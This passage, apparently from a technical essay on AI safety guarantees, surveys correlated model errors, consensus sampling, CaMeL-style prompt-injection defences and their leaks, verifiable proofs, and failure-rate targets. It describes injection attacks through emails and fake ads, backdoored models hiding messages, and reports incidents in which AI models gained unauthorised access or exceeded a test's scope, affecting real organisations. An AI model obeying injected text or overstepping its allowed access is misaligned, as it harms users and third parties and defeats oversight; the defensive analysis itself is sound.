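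The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with these versions.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, mostly with ten options, the average for pairs of 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from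 different companies.

Some of this agreement comes from errors in the tests, since mistakes in an answer key can make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to a flawed test.

A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared errors are probably not the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, since counting every model equally also lets weak models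 outvote a strong one.

Adding models to a panel helps less than adding independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models from seven families, used together as judges, provided as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

The effect of correlation is greatest when failures are rare. If one model accepts a false claim with probability p1 and another with probability p2, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

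P(both accept it) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)).

If two models each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together 0.01% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.25, that rate rises to about 0.26%. At that correlation, adding a second, equally reliable model reduces the failure rate by at most a factor of four, or two bits, however reliable the models are.

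A correlation of 0.25 is realistic. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that average correlation between the written verdicts of 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. They also trained small programs to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of program, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker from another company may therefore add very little if it also makes more mistakes.

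Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well their replies compress together. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure made about a tenth fewer errors under majority vote than equally capable groups, an improvement of about 0.15 bits.

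These studies mostly concern knowledge and reasoning, and the correlations could differ for safety failures. But the Gray Swan benchmark uses attacks that tended to work on more than one model, so models do share some safety failures, and an attacker who faces several models will look for them.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way to use repetition on decisions that have no single correct answer. He wanted to build a capable agent from many calls to weaker ones. If each call has a 1% chance of being bad and one bad call can ruin the result, ten calls fail almost 10% of the time. Reliability amplification was a second procedure to bring the failure rate back down.

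In his basic scheme, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. Let ε be the chance that an agent is bad. The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, and the chance that two or three are bad is only about 3ε², so the result depends on how well the two good agents can recognise a bad proposal.

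If they always reject the bad proposal, each round turns a failure rate of ε into about 3ε². Starting from 1%, five rounds of grouping by threes, with 243 agents in all, would bring the failure rate below 2^-128. If the bad proposal still wins one time in ten, each round only multiplies the rate by about 0.3, and reaching the same target would take about 70 rounds and more than 10^33 agents. If it wins one time in three, which is no better than picking at random, the failure rate does not fall.

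The scheme also requires good agents to agree on what to do. Christiano gives an example in which each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%. When a task takes several steps, the agents also have to agree on a plan, so that the others can continue if one fails.

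The agents must also be about equally capable, because a much more capable malicious agent could persuade two honest ones. The chance of failure must be small on every input. If most agents fail on some question, voting makes failure there more likely, so Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem. Three copies of one trained model would be equally capable, but all three would have anything harmful the model learned in training.

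### Consensus sampling

When several models come from different developers, it may be reasonable to assume that some are safe without knowing which. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm for this situation. One motivation is that a malicious model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture so that provably nobody could detect it by inspecting the picture.

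The algorithm uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. In each round, it picks a model at random, takes one output from it, and calculates how likely every model was to produce that output. It accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer.

Suppose one of three models is malicious and always produces a certain harmful output, while each of the other two produces it with probability 10^-9. The algorithm picks the malicious model in a third of the rounds. It then accepts the harmful output with probability 10^-9 divided by about 1/3, or about 3 × 10^-9. The algorithm therefore outputs it with probability about 10^-9 per round, or at most about 10^-8 in ten rounds.

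Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. The bound holds whatever the other models do, and nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a lower risk than that of the safest models. To guarantee a risk of at most 2^-128, a developer would need s models that were already at least that safe.

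The algorithm is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for fifty. The overlap can be large for yes-or-no questions, but for long texts it can shrink exponentially with length, and the algorithm would then almost never answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that flips a coin after the last round to decide whether to give no answer or return one of the rejected outputs.

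In a small experiment with an image model, a malicious source hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. With four rounds, the algorithm answered all 30 prompts and never returned any of these pictures. This was an easy case because the two safe sources were the same model and overlapped completely.

The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk grows with repeated use. If the same jailbreak works on every model, the method has no safe models to rely on. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to work better against a backdoor planted in a minority of the models than against jailbreaks.

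### A simple second channel

It is sometimes possible to multiply two small probabilities without assuming that two systems fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have no faults at all. Then

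P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect),

where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.

If both channels certainly had faults, their failures would be dependent, as Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) note, so multiplying their failure rates would be wrong. The formula avoids this problem by using the chance that B has any fault instead of B's failure rate. The system never fails if B is perfect, and if B has a fault, at worst B fails every time A does, which makes the system's failure rate equal to A's.

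Suppose an agent tries to send an email outside the company in one task in 1,000, and a short program is meant to block every such email. If engineers put the chance of a fault in that program at 1%, the chance that an email gets out during a given task is at most one in 100,000. This figure combines the agent's failure rate with the engineers' degree of belief that the program is faulty. If the program does have a fault, emails could get out in as many as one task in 1,000 until somebody fixes it.

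The engineers also can't simply multiply the estimates for the two channels if a single cause could make both fail. For example, a vague company rule could lead both the agent and the blocking program to treat an outside address as internal.

To reduce the system's failure probability from A's one in 1,000 to 2^-128, the engineers would need to put the chance of a fault in B below about 3 × 10^-36. No one could justify such confidence, given how often published proofs turn out to be wrong. An attacker can also make A fail far more than once in 1,000 demands. If A fails on every demand the attacker chooses, the only protection left is the 99% chance that B is perfect.

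Channel A can be a model of any size, but B has to be simple. The checker in auto mode can't serve as B because it is a language model with known failures. B could be a short program that compares email addresses with a list, or a small one that checks mathematical proofs. Nobody knows how to write a program that simple to check a requirement such as not deceiving the user.

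## Which safety properties can be guaranteed with negligible failure?

A safety property can have a negligible failure probability if developers can define it exactly and can enforce or check it with something much simpler than the model. They can do both for an agent's permissions, for where its data may go, and for answers that a short program can check. They can't yet do so for honesty or harmlessness, because nobody has an exact definition of either.

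### Separating instructions from data

An attacker can't trick an agent into sending email if the agent has no tool for sending it. But a useful assistant usually needs such tools, and it also has to read text written by strangers.

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent do both. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. One model, the planner, receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, gets the address from it and sends the reminder. A second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it send or delete anything. An ordinary program called the interpreter runs the planner's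 steps.

Whoever wrote the email can still make the second model return the wrong address. The interpreter therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In Willison's example, the address came from an email, so the interpreter asks the user before sending the reminder unless the user already trusts that address.

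CaMeL is meant to guarantee that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, and that data can't reach a tool if the policy forbids it. Neither guarantee requires a model to recognise an attack. The failure probability is zero if the interpreter, the tags and the policy are all correct. The risk, as with a cipher, is that one of these assumptions is false.

### What the protection costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks with data that includes some planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and reported that it completed 77% of the tasks. Later tests by other researchers found lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands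 tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, all tasks | 77% | 84% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw's own defence |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | 38% | 67% and 71% with CaMeL's policy checks off |

The tests used different models and settings, and adapting CaMeL to a new test program may have lowered its score. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task with CaMeL took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

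In this benchmark, the policy checks stopped few attacks and cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about half. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that Garby and colleagues completed with the checks off, and in none with the checks on. Most attacks failed even without the checks because they needed an action that the plan didn't contain. For example, an attacker can't steal money through a plan that only reads recent transactions. Given these figures, a developer might reasonably turn the checks off, but an attacker who knows the plan can concentrate on the values it uses, such as the account number in a payment.

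Microsoft's FIDES is designed to leave fewer tasks unfinished. Its planner chooses one step at a time and can see tool results, except for data that would restrict what it may do next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo with suitable policies. With OpenAI's o1 and the policies enforced, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner.

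Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planner can't see what will appear there. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write branches for many possible screens. The plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

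### Losing track of a label

The guarantee holds only if the tags are correct, and Garby and colleagues found ways for CaMeL to fail to track them. Suppose a program starts with two public values, A and B, both set to "true". If a customer's secret bank balance is high, the program changes A to "false", and CaMeL tags A as secret. The next line changes B to "false" if A is "true". When the balance is high, this line has no effect, so CaMeL never tags B. B is then "true" exactly when the balance is high, and the program can email B to anyone.

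LLMbda is a small programming language for agents, designed to prevent leaks of private data. Its designers used the proof checker Lean to prove that, roughly, changing data an observer may not see can't change the probabilities of what the observer does see, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes at runtime. This is a much stronger result than a test that finds no leaks, though someone still has to label the data correctly.

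Some tasks require an exception. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, untrusted text has to determine the payment. Garby and colleagues let their agent's planner approve this use of untrusted text before the file is read. With this exception, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the attacker had replaced the bill, so the agent paid the wrong person while following the approved plan.

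Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which CaMeL protects each of three agents individually. A user asks the system to summarize job applications and send the summary to a colleague. One agent reads the applications from a database where an attacker has hidden an instruction. A coordinating agent puts the summary into a written request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

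They fixed this by sending the instruction and the untrusted data through separate channels. They then tested five models on 949 attacks each.

| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with labels kept between agents | 0.0% |

The step from 0.2% to zero may look small, but it removed the known route by which the remaining attacks had succeeded.

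Early commercial versions also have gaps. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for FIDES in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The support does not yet cover all tools. Microsoft has also added FIDES to its software for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), that version treats data as trusted and public if it comes from a tool the developer forgot to label, so one missing label can remove the protection without warning. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft is asking developers whether they would accept the inconvenience.

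An attacker can also deceive the agent without giving it instructions. Foerster and colleagues put fake cookie notices inside advertisements. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The guarantee held because the agent never left its plan, but it didn't protect the user from this attack.

### Does a security fix have to work every time?

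Willison argues that a security fix should work every time when applied correctly. His example is SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a name, a visitor can type a piece of a command instead, and the database will run it. With parameterised SQL, the website sends the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the command. A programmer may forget to do this somewhere, but correcting the mistake restores full protection.

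A filter that catches 99% of prompt injections lets the other 1% through even when nobody has made a mistake. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises users never to give one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of these can't leak private data to an attacker in this way.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that prompt injection differs from SQL injection, which parameterised queries properly prevent. It sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equally complete fix. A language model processes instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary to enforce. According to The Record, the agency thinks the best anyone can hope for is to make attacks less likely or less harmful. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says organisations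 have to manage the residual risk through design and operation. If a system can't tolerate this risk, the agency says, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs", as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

Partial defences are still worth having. A filter that stops 99% of attacks makes a casual attacker a hundred times less likely to succeed, and it can help with problems that labels can't address, such as a false bill. But it shouldn't be the only safeguard against an irreversible action, because attackers can keep trying.

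Test results alone often can't distinguish the two kinds of defence. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks both with CaMeL and with no protection. Without CaMeL, the result depends on how the model responds to those particular attacks, and a new attack could succeed.

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two pairs of defences, each pair with an attack success rate of zero. The first pair, a warning in the model's instructions and a keyword filter, also blocked all 20 legitimate actions in the test. The second pair required a recorded confirmation for risky actions and checked their details against fixed rules, and it allowed all 20. In a separate test of the confirmation check alone, repeated attacks led the model to propose the harmful action in 83% of cases, and the check blocked it every time. On another benchmark, the warning and keyword filter let through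 one of only 16 attacks (6.2%).

### Answers that come with a proof

A user can also avoid trusting a model by requiring a proof with each answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum call a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and a proof that a simple checking program, the verifier, accepts. The verifier must almost never accept a wrong answer, whatever model produced it.

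One experiment used greatest common divisors. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7 and supplies the numbers 6 and −5 as proof, because 6 × 77 − 5 × 91 = 7. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 7 divides both 77 and 91. Any common divisor of 77 and 91 must also divide 6 × 77 − 5 × 91, which is 7, so no common divisor can be larger. If the verifier works correctly, it never accepts a wrong answer.

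Other verifiers make random checks and have a small chance of error. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of two large matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. If C is wrong anywhere, at least half of all possible lists will make the check fail. After 128 independent checks, the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most 2^-128. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the 128 checks take about 4% of the work of multiplying the matrices by the ordinary method.

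The limit on the failure probability holds even if the model is malicious, because nobody can predict the random choices in advance, as in the Miller-Rabin test for primes.

But the verifier can't make the model produce a correct answer. In the experiment with greatest common divisors, a small model trained on plain examples of proofs gave a correct answer with a valid proof about 60% of the time. Training on proofs with intermediate steps raised this to 96%. The other 4% of the time, the user gets no verified answer. Getting no answer is acceptable for a calculation that someone can repeat, but it could be dangerous for a system that has to act immediately, such as a car's brakes.

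The method also requires an exact definition of a correct answer. A company can ask a model to prove that a program sorts every list. If the company forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

### Certificates for small changes to an input

Some guarantees apply to the network itself. Randomised smoothing can certify that no small change to an image will change its label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) introduced the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, uses the network to label each copy, and returns the most common label.

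Suppose the network gives the label "cat" to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. An attacker who changes the image also shifts the noisy copies. In the worst case, all the copies with other labels lie in the direction of the shift. Even then, "cat" remains the most common label for any change smaller than

R = σ × Φ^-1(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ^-1(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. R is called the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image.

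Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so the tester estimates p from a sample. If all n copies get the label "cat", then p is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. The rule of three uses the same calculation with a different confidence level. For 100,000 copies that all agree, this bound gives the following results.

| Chance that the certificate is wrong | Largest share of copies with other labels | Certified radius |
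|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007% | 3.8σ |
| 2^-128 | 0.089% | 3.1σ |

Reducing the allowed chance of error from one in a thousand to a cryptographic level shrinks the radius by less than a fifth. To keep the original radius, a tester needs about 1.3 million copies, or 13 times as many. Extreme confidence takes relatively little extra testing here because the tester is ruling out a failure share of about one in a thousand, not one of 2^-128.

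The property is narrow. If each number in the image runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the radius at a failure probability of 2^-128 is about 1.6. A standard test image contains 150,528 numbers, so an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each by only about one brightness step out of 255. Changing a few pixels a lot could also stay within the radius, but rotating the image or putting a hat on the cat would usually exceed it.

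The certificate also doesn't show that "cat" is the right label. Near the edge of the radius, the vote can be almost tied, so the classifier may need many more copies to find the winner or may give no answer. Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label against changes of up to 0.5 for only 49% of their ImageNet test images.

Similar methods exist for text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to stop attackers from getting a harmful request past a filter by adding text to the end. The method removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to a fixed limit, and runs the filter on every version. If the filter catches the original request, the method also catches it with any added ending up to the limit, because one of the versions is the original. An attacker can avoid the guarantee by rewording the request.

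### Exact verification and compact proofs

Exact verification covers every input in a given range rather than a sample. Many networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units output zero, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations, and a computer can check whether any input in the range breaks the requirement. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of zero and nonzero units, but a verifier can rule out large groups of them at once.

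In 2017, Katz and colleagues used this approach in *Reluplex* to check networks of that size for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One requirement covered every situation in which another aircraft was far away and much slower. Later tools can check image networks with millions of parameters, but often only for tiny changes to one image at a time. Leading language models are far larger, and the requirements people care about for them are much harder to express as ranges of numbers.

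Exact verification has no random error, but its calculations may not match those of the computer that runs the network. Jia and Rinard found inputs that caused errors in networks that a verifier had certified as safe. The verification assumed exact arithmetic, but the computer rounded its results.

Interpretability, the study of how a network produces its outputs, might make proofs shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. In the main case, the list had four numbers, each with 64 possible values, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. A computer can prove such a model's accuracy by trying them all, but Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the model's calculations to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less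 computation.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies and found that a better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs. But the shorter proofs usually gave weaker bounds, because they had to assume the worst about each unexplained part of the calculation, and those small allowances added up. The resulting proof can be valid and still allow the model to fail a few percent of the time.

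### Guaranteed safe AI

The broadest proposal is to guarantee that an AI system's effects on the world are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must produce a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification in that world model.

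The main argument for this programme is that a proof can cover every situation in the world model, while tests can't cover every situation and may mislead people if a system recognises that it is being tested. An untrusted AI could even write the proof, since a small program can check it. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for this work, including uses in limited areas such as running an electricity grid. An engineer can describe a grid's voltages and currents fairly well, and "no line carries more than its safe load" is an exact requirement.

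Critics doubt that the approach can extend to the most serious risks, and I think Andrew Dickson makes the strongest objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is only about the symbols in the model, and that the important threats are too complicated to model well enough. To prove that a new molecule will harm nobody, for example, researchers would need an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of the people exposed to it.

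This objection is hard to answer for biology but much weaker for an electricity grid.

The working systems of 2026 are much narrower. LLMbda has a proved guarantee, but its specification covers only the flow of data inside a program. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full proposal on a small scale. It combines a written policy with a model of what an agent's tools do, and calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next action breaks the policy.

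In one of their examples, an agent is about to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier gives a 45% chance that the first message contains company secrets and a 25% chance that the second does. A monitor that checks each message against a 50% threshold would let both through. But the chance that at least one contains secrets could be as high as 45% + 25% = 70%, so a monitor that compares this upper bound with the threshold blocks the action. The upper bound holds however the two events are correlated, while assuming independence would give only 59%.

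The limit can't be much better than the measurements used to calculate it. If a tool for removing private details has no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, and ten uses in one task could raise the total bound to 1%. The calculation is rigorous, but the result is far above 2^-128. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers can't make the tools fail more often.

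### Which requirements have an exact definition?

The requirements on a model's conduct differ mainly in whether anyone can write them down.

| Requirement | Exact definition | Possible enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within permissions | every action is on an approved list | a program that checks each action |
| Keeping data private | no private value reaches an unauthorised reader | labels and a policy |
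| Giving a correct answer | a stated relation between question and answer | a proof and a simple verifier |
| Ignoring small changes to an input | the same output within a stated distance | smoothing or exact verification |
| Honesty | none that covers ordinary conversation | tests and monitoring |
| Harmlessness | none | tests and monitoring |
| Doing what the user intended | none | tests and monitoring |

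Better proof methods would not fill the gaps in the last three rows. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* discusses whether theorems about interactive proofs could help a weak verifier get true answers from a much more powerful AI. These theorems all start from a mathematical statement of the claim to verify. Aaronson asks how anyone would write such a statement for an AI being nice and doing what he wants, and he suggests that writing it may be 90% of the problem.

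Developers can still separate out parts of these requirements that can be defined exactly. If an agent reports that it ran a set of tests, a program can compare the report with a log that the agent can't edit. This would catch every false claim to have run the tests, provided the report has a fixed format. It would not catch a misleading explanation of why the tests failed. Similarly, a permission check can ensure that an agent emails only the accounting department, but the agent could still send accounting a false invoice.

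## What failure rate should be the target?

A developer can set a target by dividing the number of failures they would tolerate in a year by the estimated number of chances the system will have to fail. For a service as busy as ChatGPT, tolerating about one failure a year gives a target of about 2^-40 per request. That is far below the failure rates reported in current system cards, but about 2^88 times as large as 2^-128.

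### From exposure to a rate

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a deployed system could fail in a given period. If a service answers N requests a year and each fails with probability p, then

expected failures per year = N × p.

A billion requests a day is 3.65 × 10^11 a year. For one expected failure a year, the failure probability per request, p, has to be about 2.7 × 10^-12, or 2^-38.

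At that rate, most years would still include a failure. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−Np), or 63% when Np is 1. A developer who wants only a 1% chance of any failure in a year needs Np to be about 0.01, so p must be about 2.7 × 10^-14, or 2^-45.

The largest services are busier than this. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026, and they send more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. Elfsight dates the message count to mid-2025, so the current number is probably higher. People also send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

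| Requests a day | Rate for one expected failure a year | Rate for a 1% chance of any failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2^-38.4 | 2^-45.0 |
| 2.5 billion | 2^-39.7 | 2^-46.4 |
| 10 billion | 2^-41.7 | 2^-48.4 |

An outdated request volume changes the estimate little, because doubling the number of requests adds only one bit. Choosing the wrong unit can cause a larger error. For example, if an agent produces 200 model outputs during one task and any of them can cause the failure, the target per output has to be 200 times lower than the target per task.

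These targets are far above 2^-128 because a model has far fewer chances to fail than a cipher does. ChatGPT's users send about 2^40 messages a year, all through OpenAI's servers, while someone attacking an AES key might make 2^80 guesses in private. Designers of multi-party computation accept 2^-40 because a cheater also has few chances. If ChatGPT failed with probability 2^-128 per message, its users would wait about 4 × 10^26 years for the first failure.

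A developer who can put a price on each failure can also work out how many to tolerate. If a failure costs h on average and the developer accepts an expected loss of L a year, p can be at most L / (N × h). For example, if each leaked password costs $10,000, an accepted loss of $100,000 a year allows an average of ten leaks a year. The formula doesn't account for who bears the loss, and in this example the developer chooses L while it is users whose passwords are leaked.

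### Attackers with a copy of the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it privately, so the number of requests the developer serves no longer limits the number of attempts. A thousand processors that each produce 100 short replies a second from a small model would make about 3 × 10^12 attempts a year, more than three times ChatGPT's volume.

Random attempts alone would still not justify a target of 2^-128, because running a model takes much more work than testing a key. A model that uses 10 billion parameters for each token needs about 2^41 operations for a reply of 100 tokens, while testing an AES key takes perhaps 2^10. An attacker with enough computing power to test 2^80 keys could therefore produce only about 2^49 replies. A failure rate of 2^-69 would keep that attacker's chance of seeing a failure below one in a million.

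But attackers who have the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful reply more likely, instead of trying prompts at random. The developer also can't recall the model once an attacker finds a prompt that works. A useful target for a public model therefore has to include how much effort the attacker can make, as a concrete security claim does. AISI's experts needed 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak, which suggests that it takes very little effort to break current models.

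### Failures with a shared cause

The formula N × p gives the right average even if failures have a common cause, but it doesn't show whether they happen together. Suppose two services handle the same number of requests. One has independent failures about once a year. The other has a faulty update once in a thousand years on average, which causes a thousand failures. Both have the same failure rate per request. The second service has a 99.9% chance of a year without failures, but when it fails, a thousand people need help at once. This hardly matters if the failures are rude replies, but a thousand simultaneous break-ins could do much more harm than the same number spread over a thousand years.

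*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases like the ones in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search found four serious incidents, about one in 120 million transcripts, or 2^-27. All four had a shared cause, since they came from hacking tests in which the same outside partner told Claude that it had no internet access when it did.

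The rate can be very high in a setting like those tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise that AISI gave to Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Someone planning a similar test should expect a rate closer to one in five than to one in 120 million.

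Safeguards can also fail for every user at once. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one in a million requests for it, and a filter independently misses one in a million of those replies. Their combined failure rate would be 10^-12. If the filter is off for 32 seconds in a year, the average rate for that year doubles. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which is nearly a million times as long as 32 seconds. A gap may expose only some requests, but a developer who multiplies two small failure rates also needs to know how quickly someone would notice if one safeguard stopped working.

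### Targets in aviation, industry and nuclear power

Other industries have numerical targets, but each target counts something different.

| Field | Target | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | 10^-9 per flight-hour | one type of system failure that would prevent safe flight and landing |
| IEC 61508, highest level, continuous use | 10^-9 to 10^-8 per hour | dangerous failures of one safety function |
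| IEC 61508, highest level, occasional use | 10^-5 to 10^-4 per demand | occasions when a safety function fails to act |
| US nuclear power | 10^-4 per reactor-year | serious damage to a reactor's core |
| UK nuclear power | 10^-6 per plant-year | the risk of death to a member of the public |

The aviation and UK nuclear figures appear in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

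Aviation regulators derived their limit of 10^-9 per hour for each possible catastrophic system failure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, so the regulators set a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, and divided the limit equally among them.

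An AI developer could likewise start from a tolerable total failure rate and divide it among types of failure. This only works if the list of types is nearly complete. Aircraft engineers can build their list by going through an aircraft system by system, but nobody has a comparable breakdown of a language model's behaviour.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For an emergency valve or another device that acts only occasionally, level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter. However good their analysis, engineers can't claim under the standard that a single electronic safety system has a failure probability below 10^-5 per demand, or below 10^-9 per hour if it is in continuous use. According to the standard, these are the lowest rates currently achievable with a relatively complex system. An engineer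 who needs a lower rate has to add a separate safeguard.

UK nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 10^-4 per plant-year unacceptable and one below 10^-6 broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is a matter of judgement.

Nuclear power also has a long enough record to compare with its targets. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the US target of 10^-4 per reactor-year, we would expect about two reactors to have had serious core damage. At least five have, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, since the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that never had to meet the US target. The three failures at Fukushima had a single cause, a tsunami that disabled the cooling of several reactors at once.

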